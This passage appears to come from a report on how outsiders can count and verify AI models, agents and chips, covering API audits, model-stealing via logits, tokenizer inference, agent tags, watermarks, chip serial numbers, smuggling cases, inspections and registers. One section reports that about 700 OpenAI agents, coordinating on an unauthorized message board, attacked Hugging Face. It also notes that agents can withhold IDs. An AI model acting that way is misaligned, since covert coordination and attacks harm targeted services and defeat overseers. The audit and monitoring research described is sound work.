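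They then audited 31 endpoints, each of them one model as offered by one provider, in the summer of 2024. All of them served Llama models, whose parameters Meta has published, so the researchers could run the genuine model themselves for comparison. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, but a failure does not prove that the provider substituted another model, because compression or a settings mistake also changes the answers. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

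The test also works on closed models if the developer's own service supplies the reference answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on resellers that claimed to offer official models. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed measurably from OpenAI's.

### Monitoring closed models

To find out when a developer changes a closed model, an auditor has to repeat the test every day or every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly checks with the test from 2024 would cost about $146 a year for each endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between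 requests, so the method compares averages over many requests.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published parameters. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and the other two would not give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the suspected changes were false alarms. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new servers or software. Only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, return the probabilities it needs.

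None of the 37 suspected changes was at OpenAI, where the researchers had monitored 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. If the method would have caught any change, finding none in that time suggests with 95 percent confidence that each endpoint changes less than about once every two years (3/6.9 = 0.43 a year). This is little evidence of the pace of OpenAI's research, since a company can train any number of new models without changing an endpoint it already sells.

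In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter. This makes checks that need only one token more expensive, though the change may have been unrelated to monitoring.

The best current method for detecting changes in closed models doesn't require access to token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which a model's two most probable next tokens are almost equally likely. They set the randomness to its minimum, so the model should always output the more probable token. On these prompts, tiny numerical differences between runs still determine which token it outputs. Even a slight change to the model's parameters usually breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

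An auditor can find such prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check needed only three new answers per prompt, or 15 tokens in all.

The method scored 0.9 on nine small models that the researchers had deliberately altered. The score is the probability that the method rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.61 at about the same cost.

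A single check of one prompt would give many false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, three answers from an evenly split pair of tokens will all be the same a quarter of the time:

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

Averaging over five prompts helps. In a live trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes in 23 days. Together AI's public list of updates confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for an old model from Mistral to a newer model.

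Most of the 53 endpoints were cheap, so the trial provides less evidence about the most advanced models. In a wider search, the researchers found usable prompts for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. They could not test two others because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

### When a provider swaps models on only some requests

A provider can save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. The other nine answers still come from the advertised model, so a sample of the provider's answers looks much like a sample from that model alone. The provider might also recognize an auditor's prompts and use the advertised model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests.

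In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also use ordinary prompts and judge each answer separately. They run their own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for harmless differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, they count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In one set of trials, an endpoint failed if more than 7 of its 200 answers were this surprising.

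On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the method by Mei and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent. When a substitute model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the method caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. Mei and colleagues also tried the test by Gao and colleagues, which caught no substitutes, but they had adapted it themselves and were promoting a rival method. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. Their method caught one version of that release 42 percent of the time when the answers were short, but almost never when they were long. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used on models with secret parameters.

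All of these methods require answers to compare, so they can identify only models that outsiders can use, not those that a developer runs internally.

### What outputs reveal about a model's size

Before a language model produces a token, it condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The model's last layer then uses the list to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens or more.

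An outsider who can see these scores can work out the width. For example, a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens produces five scores for each prompt, and each set of five is a weighted sum of the same two sets. Once the outsider has the scores for two prompts, adding multiples of them will reproduce the scores for any third prompt. With a width of 3, this would take the scores for three prompts. For a real model, the outsider keeps collecting sets of scores until the earlier sets can reproduce any new one. The number of sets needed to do this is the width.

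Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this works on commercial models. They found that two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, but did not publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated it at about 4,096.

The width alone does not give the total number of parameters. In a standard design the total is roughly 12 × layers × width², so a model with a width of 4,096 would have about 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and 19 billion with 96. Some designs also have many alternative sections in each layer, which adds parameters without changing the width.

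After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder to exploit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models still returned some probabilities in 2025. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly, so that one set is no longer an exact weighted sum of others. The alterations must be small enough that the answers do not get noticeably worse.

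### What a tokenizer reveals about training data

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens. Most developers build theirs by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighboring pair in a large sample of text. The finished tokenizer includes the merges in order, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) uses that order to work out what the sample contained.

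Suppose the sample was a mixture of English and computer code. In this invented example, "t" followed by "h" makes up 3 percent of the pairs in English and 0.5 percent in code, while two spaces in a row make up 4 percent of the pairs in code and none in English. If English is a share s of the mixture, "th" is the more common pair when

3s + 0.5(1 − s) > 4(1 − s)

which means that s is more than 54 percent. A tokenizer that merged "th" before the two spaces must have come from a sample that was mostly English. Other merges set upper limits, and thousands of them together can narrow the answer to a small range.

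With this method, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39 percent of the text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. For the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers, they estimated that about 60 percent was code. The models' training data may have a different mix. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by extending GPT-3.5's, so part of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choice of text.

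Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizers with Claude 3 in March 2024, four months before the paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted the change. Companies that release models for others to run have to include the tokenizer because the model is useless without it.

A model's width and training mix resemble the wheel molds behind the Panther estimate because they describe the maker's equipment but not the number of units made. A mold can make only so many tires a day, but a model's width does not limit how many copies the developer can run. A larger model does need more computing for each token, so its size would help someone who already knew how many chips the developer had to estimate how many tokens it could produce.

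### Tags on public code

Coding agents leave some of the best public evidence of how much work AI systems do. Many programmers store and share their code on the website GitHub, where a saved change is called a commit and a proposal to add changes is called a pull request. When an agent writes the code, the commit or pull request often carries a tag that identifies the agent.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, present a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from 116,211 projects and 72,189 developers. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence that AIDev uses to identify the agents' work: agents' accounts, labels added by the agent's platform, and commit details that show a nonhuman author. Other researchers use the names agents give their working copies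 of a project. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), for example, names beginning with "codex/" identify OpenAI's agent.

Such a count is a minimum, provided the tags are genuine. If a programmer removes a tag or copies an agent's code into their own commit, that code won't be counted. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. It probably varies a lot between agents, because some open pull requests themselves while others work on a programmer's computer and leave that step to the programmer.

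This makes the agents hard to compare. In AIDev's selection of 33,596 pull requests from more popular projects, Codex accounts for 21,799, or 65 percent, and Claude Code for 459, or 1.4 percent. Programmers may have used Codex more, but its work may also have been easier to recognize. The EWD could correct for the surplus of aircraft tires in its collection because it also had their serial numbers, but AIDev has no second source for making a similar correction.

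As with skipped serial numbers, the count would still show growth correctly if the missing share stayed the same. But a company can change its agent's default settings in a day, and the count would then jump or fall with no change in the work.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first version of the AIDev dataset, which had 456,535 pull requests. The later version has twice as many. The selection from popular projects grew nearly fivefold, from 7,122 pull requests to 33,596, but much of that growth came from lowering the minimum number of stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, from 500 to 100 per project.

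The figures are also getting old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the pull requests in the later selection date from December 2024 to July 2025. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) still gives the total as 932,791.

The lack of private code is a much larger gap for anyone interested in AI research. AI companies keep most of their research code in private projects, so AIDev mainly shows what their customers do in public. The available figures for the companies' own code are shares that the companies report themselves.

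A leak could give outsiders something closer to a serial number. GitHub numbers each project's pull requests, bug reports and other issues in a single sequence. If screenshots of an AI company's private project, taken a month apart, showed numbers 40,000 and 46,000, people and agents together would have opened about 6,000 items that month. Outsiders could not tell from the numbers how many of these were pull requests or how many came from agents.

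Even a complete count of pull requests would not give the number of agent instances, because one instance can open several pull requests, several instances can work on the same one, and agents that only review other agents' code open none.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. In one common design, the system uses a secret key, usually together with the preceding token, to divide the vocabulary into two halves before generating each token. The model then slightly favors tokens from one half. Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens.

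In ordinary text of 200 tokens, about 100 would come from the favored half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above 100, so it almost certainly has the watermark. The method works less well on code, where often only one token is correct, so the model cannot favor another.

Google has used a text watermark called SynthID in Gemini. Someone with the key and a representative sample of web pages could estimate what share Gemini wrote. The estimate would cover only the text people publish, which may be a small part of what Gemini produces.

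A standard watermark is also the same for every copy of the model. Like a maker's name on a tire, it doesn't show whether two watermarked texts came from one agent instance or two. A developer could build a number for each instance into the watermark, but outsiders would need the key to read it. Without the key, they could at most notice a watermark's effect on the answers, as Gao and colleagues did in their trials.

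### Who counted the agents in the Hugging Face incident

One of the few public counts of agent instances comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

These numbers come from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI let two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work in its offices for a total of six days. They received transcripts of what each agent had done and a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. A text search for references to the board found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

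To check whether their collection was missing any agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. This method resembles comparing two lists in capture–recapture, but a random message is more likely to come from an agent that wrote a lot, so the collection could be missing a larger share of the agents that posted only once or twice.

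The figure of 700 is probably less certain, because it depends both on whether each agent used the board and on what the agent was doing. METR left much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The agents' names would have been a poor basis for a count. The investigators first thought that PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents had used it, and the first had handed its work to the second as the first's computing budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

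On its own, Hugging Face could have counted only what reached its systems, such as requests, accounts and network addresses. Several agents can share an account or an address, and one agent can use several, so none of these counts gives the number of agents. Even a perfect count of the agents that reached its systems would have missed the roughly 500 that used the board without joining the attack.

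It would also have missed nearly all the other agents in the same experiments. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that Hugging Face might have detected were at most 3.5 percent.

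## Serial numbers and markings on AI chips and servers

AI chips are more like German tanks than AI models are, because factories make chips in batches and number each one, and nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Most AI work runs on chips called accelerators, and a server usually holds several.

Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide have equipment advanced enough to make AI chips, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A factory prints many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer. Other plants cut the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, and seal them in packages that go onto circuit boards and into servers. Like the German tank makers, a chip maker needs markings to trace a faulty batch.

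### The markings and who can read them

An accelerator and its server can carry several markings, and some are much easier for an outsider to see than others:

| Marking | Where it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and lot codes | Printed on the chip's package | Anyone who opens the server and removes the cooling equipment |
| Printed serial number | On a label on the circuit board, the server or its box | Warehouse staff, technicians and inspectors |
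| Electronic serial number | Stored permanently in the chip | Anyone who can run the right software on it |
| Signing key | A secret number inside the chip | Nobody, if the chip is secure, though outsiders can check signatures made with it |

The signing key protects against forgery. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector uses a matching public key to confirm which chip signed it. A smuggler can print any serial number on a label, but cannot produce the signature without the key. Shavit warns that an attacker with unlimited access to a chip can defeat such protections, although most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find.

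The server has its own serial number from the company that assembled it, just as a tank had a chassis number as well as a gearbox number. If a company numbers its AI servers and its ordinary servers in the same series, an estimate based on those numbers will overstate how many AI servers it makes.

It is unclear whether any AI accelerator's serial numbers run in order of production, and none of the estimates of chip output described below uses them. An analyst could test whether they do by sorting chips by serial number and checking whether the date codes also get later, as the EWD did with Continental's tires.

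A representative sample of serial numbers would be hard to get because AI companies buy chips by the thousand and keep them in guarded buildings. A technician's photographs of one rack might show dozens of serial numbers, but the chips might all have come in one delivery. Used servers offered for sale would be more varied, though older.

People who rent chips can sometimes read their electronic identifiers too. Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, supplies management software that displays them, and some cloud services let customers run it. Suppose an outsider rents 100 chips one week and 100 the next, and five chips are in both batches. The capture–recapture formula would give an estimate of about 2,000 chips in the service's pool (100 × 100 / 5). The estimate would be sound only if the service assigned its chips at random, and it would leave out the chips a developer keeps for its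 own research.

### Who made the parts in Huawei's processors

Analysts have identified hidden suppliers of Chinese AI chips, as the EWD did for German weapons.

TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, one of the leading AI processors from China's Huawei. According to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the firm concluded that TSMC of Taiwan made the dies. TechInsights also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and an older type of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need.

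Firms that do this work read any names and codes on the package and the die, but they also photograph the circuits and compare them with known products. A manufacturer can leave its name off a die much more easily than disguise how it built the die. TSMC may therefore have been identified without any markings.

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, so someone else presumably ordered the dies. According to a forum repost of the Bloomberg story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, TSMC replied that the dies seemed to be of a kind TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and shipping them. If so, Huawei was assembling new processors from old stock, and the age of the dies would be little help in dating the processors.

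A teardown of a few samples cannot show how many processors Huawei has, and the published estimates come from other evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei has about 2.9 million TSMC dies, according to the reposted story. TrendForce reports that sources cited by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, put the number at over 2 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so the first estimate would allow up to 1.45 million processors and the second about a million.

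Either number of dies is an upper limit on the number of finished processors, just as the number of V-1 parts was an upper limit on the number of flying bombs. Huawei also needs memory for every processor, and industry sources told CSIS that only about three-quarters of the 910Cs had made it through the final packaging stage.

### Estimates from revenue and electricity

Most public estimates of how many AI chips exist start from financial data. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, draws on company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. For Nvidia and its competitor AMD, Epoch AI divides each company's revenue among its products and estimates an average price for each product. If a hypothetical chip brought in $12 billion and its estimated average price was $30,000, the estimate would be 400,000 units sold. If the true average price was $25,000,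 the actual number would be 480,000, or 20 percent more.

The uncertainty can be considerable even for one familiar product. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*, a table of quarterly estimates, gives a central estimate of 147,645 units for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, not counting most of January. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 113,423 to 191,482, or 23 percent below the central estimate to 30 percent above it.

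If a maker numbered its chips from 1 without gaps, the serial numbers of six chips picked at random would give a 90 percent interval for the total about as narrow as this one, and the estimate would not depend on knowing the price.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total across chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together, these chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power. An H100-equivalent measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 accelerator, so the total is not the number of chips. Epoch AI's table counts an A100 as about 0.32 of an H100 and newer chips as more than one.

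Sales figures do not show which developer used the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates this from the electrical capacity a developer has added. It assumes that the developer's chips are the same mix that Nvidia was selling, allowing several months of pipeline time between sale and use.

In the documentation's own example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s that use 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that use 1,000 watts. The H100s account for 60 percent of the power Nvidia sold, so OpenAI is assumed to have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s:

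60,000,000 / 1,500 = 40,000 H100s, and 40,000,000 / 1,000 = 40,000 A100s

That is about 52,600 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had bought only H100s, the same 100 megawatts would have run about 66,700 of them, or 27 percent more computing power. A leading developer probably buys newer chips than the average customer, which would make the estimate too low.

### Relabeled chips and dummy servers

The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers a reason to tamper with labels.

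The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user. The defendants allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

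The defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses where the servers were supposed to be, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes.

The Department of Justice does not say where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says they came off the real servers, while Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says they came off shipping documents. Either way, an inspector who compared the stickers with a list of sales could have matched every number. Trying to start a server and read its electronic serial number would have exposed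 a replica, because replicas have no working chip.

In a second scheme, prosecutors say in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers employed by Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced Nvidia's labels on accelerators with the invented name "SANDKYAN" to hide their maker. The new labels would not have changed the numbers stored in the chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that an undercover agent watched the relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and that agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, an executive in Virginia, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

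Alan Hao Hsu of Texas falsified the paperwork instead. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that his shipments were described as "adapter modules", among other things. The $160 million includes chips he tried to export as well as those he did export. According to Covering Katy News, about $50 million worth reached China.

| Defendant | Status |
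|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; trial was set for 2 November 2026 |
| Chang | Still a fugitive in October 2026 |
| Gong and Yuan | In custody in December 2025, awaiting further proceedings |
| Hsu | Pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025; sentencing was set for 18 February 2026 |

Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, but the other accounts do not confirm this. Super Micro is not a defendant, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against Liaw, Chang, Gong and Yuan are allegations.

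Smuggling can make a sales-based estimate of one country's or company's chips badly wrong, because the recorded buyer no longer has them. It does not change how many chips exist, so a sales-based estimate of the world total can still be right.

### Inspecting registered chips at random

Shavit's 2023 proposal uses serial numbers to find particular chips. Governments would track each chip from the factory and record its owner in a directory. An inspector would then pick serial numbers from the directory at random and ask the owner to show those chips. Since the directory already gives the total number of chips, the serial numbers do not have to be sequential.

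The aim is to catch developers who train a large model in breach of agreed rules. Suppose 1 percent of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run. The chance that one randomly chosen chip did not take part is 0.99, and the chance of missing the run in 299 checks is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

so 299 checks would find at least one participating chip with 95 percent probability. The number is almost the same whether the directory lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. If only 0.1 percent of the chips took part, about 3,000 checks would be necessary.

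Inspectors also need evidence of what the chip has been doing. Under the proposal, the chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and compute a short code, called a hash, from the copy. The chip would store the hash, and the developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and settings. At an inspection, the developer would have to show which run produced the hash. The inspectors would check this by repeating parts of that run on computers both sides trusted.

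Shavit suggests one hash per chip every ten days on average. A chip that had worked on the run for 30 days would then have a 95 percent chance (1 − e⁻³) of holding at least one hash, so the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 314.

His own estimates of the inspections required per year, for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month, show how much easier large runs are to detect:

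| Size of the training run (arithmetic operations) | Owner has 100,000 H100s | Owner has 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

A developer gains little by training slowly on fewer chips. If it uses half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection is half as likely to find one, but inspectors have time for twice as many inspections.

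Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system that could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations. About 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's assumed stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's total for January 2026, so the same calculation would give roughly 116 inspectors for that month's stock.

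These figures assume a complete directory. If a developer trains a model entirely on unregistered chips, random checks will not find it. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to locate them all. Researchers had also broken earlier methods for checking training records by constructing false records, and Shavit left the design of a secure method to future work.

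### Legislation on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

It was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

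The committee's version did not require location tracking. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment beforehand. The defendants allegedly prepared the dummy servers before an inspection, which supports this objection. Random selection would help only if the owner had too little time to prepare.

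The strictest option is to have chips signal their location. A chip could do this by signing a message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be much more than 1,000 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer. The chip has to sign with its own key because otherwise a smuggler could have another device answer in its place.

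In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia had told him it could meet them. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

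Nvidia has since taken a step toward tracking its chips on its own. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can locate processors for US government audits.

### What the chips are doing

Even an exact count of a developer's chips would not show how it uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, with an uncertainty range for each. Each estimate combines the capacity used for research, training and inference (running finished models).

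Suppose two developers have 500,000 identical chips each. The first uses 80 percent of them to serve customers and the second uses 40 percent, leaving 100,000 chips for research at the first and 300,000 at the second. Separating training from inference would not be enough to determine how many chips each uses for research, because AI agents that do research also run on inference.

Electricity use can suggest whether chips are busy, but it is a poor guide to what they are computing. Accelerators also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit writes that there is no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training an AI model.

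The amount of research per chip changes too. If engineers find a way to train the same model with half the computing, they can run twice as many experiments on the chips they already have.

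## Registration and reporting rules that would give outsiders numbers to count

The German serial numbers helped the Allies only by accident, but a government that wants to count AI models or training runs could require developers to register them. Anyone with access to a complete register could count the entries instead of estimating the total with a formula. But the law would have to define what gets a number, and developers have less reason to keep a compulsory number accurate than one their own engineers depend on.

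### What the existing registers list

| Register | What one entry identifies | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| China's filings of generative AI services | A service offered to the public | Not included |
| The European Union's database of high-risk systems | A system for a listed use, such as hiring | Included only if the company puts them to a listed use |
| New York's registration of large frontier developers | A company | No entries of their own, but the company must report on their risks |

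Since August 2023, China has required companies to file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The filing number for Baidu's chatbot is Beijing-WenXinYiYan-20230821, which combines the place of filing, the service's Chinese name in Latin letters and a date. Some later numbers end with four more digits, apparently a sequence number. The administration publishes the list, which had 302 services at the end of 2024, so outsiders don't need to estimate the total. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

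The EU's AI Act provides for a database of systems whose uses it classes as high-risk. A company has to register even a hiring tool it builds only for itself, because the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use. AI research is not one of the listed uses, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. So an internal research model would normally be missing from the database, however capable it was.

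New York's RAISE Act comes closest to covering internal models. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* says the law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a model need not be on sale to be covered. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January 2027.

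According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, each registered company files a disclosure statement and renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owners. The company must also send the state a quarterly summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so the first one for a full quarter under the law should arrive by the end of April 2027.

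National Law Review lists no requirement to report the number of training runs, unreleased models or agents. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The public will be able to count these reports, but the models they cover are public anyway. A developer could describe its internal risks in detail every quarter without revealing how many models it had trained.

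Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If a law required a company to declare a count, an auditor with access to the company's records could in principle check it.

### Identifiers for running copies

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user, its own identifier. One part of the identifier is for the system and the other is for the instance. The instance part can be random or can include the time the instance started. A signature from the company running the system would make the identifier hard to forge.

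An ID could also link to safety documents, past incidents and the IDs of related instances. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several more agents to make them. The telephone company records the ID of each agent that calls. Investigators follow the links from those IDs back to the first agent, then trace the user through the company running it.

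A telephone company that required IDs could count the agents that used its service. It could not count agents elsewhere, but two services could estimate the total by comparing their lists, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose a search engine recorded 100,000 instances in a day, a telephone company recorded 2,000, and 50 were on both lists. The estimate would be 100,000 × 2,000 / 50, or 4 million active instances. It would be too high if agents that make calls are less likely than others to search the web, and too low if they are more likely. Comparing lists would also let companies follow a user's agents from one service to another, a risk that Chan and colleagues compare to tracking with cookies.

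The count also depends on what gets a new ID. Under the proposal, a saved chat keeps its ID when the user reopens it, but asking for a different answer creates a new instance. Ten attempts at one answer could therefore add more to the total than a month of work in one long chat. A user can also copy a conversation into a new chat, which breaks the link between the two.

Hugging Face could have used IDs to count the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked it only if the agents had presented them. An agent breaking into a service can leave out its ID, and an agent that never leaves the developer's network has no reason to show one to outsiders. For internal research agents, IDs would mainly help an auditor who could read the developer's logs.

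### The figures developers volunteer

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases".

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. The best-known result is that Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

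The percentage comes from a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions that matter most here:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
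- At AL5, AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at this level.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the measurement on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the industry's lack of a standard method.

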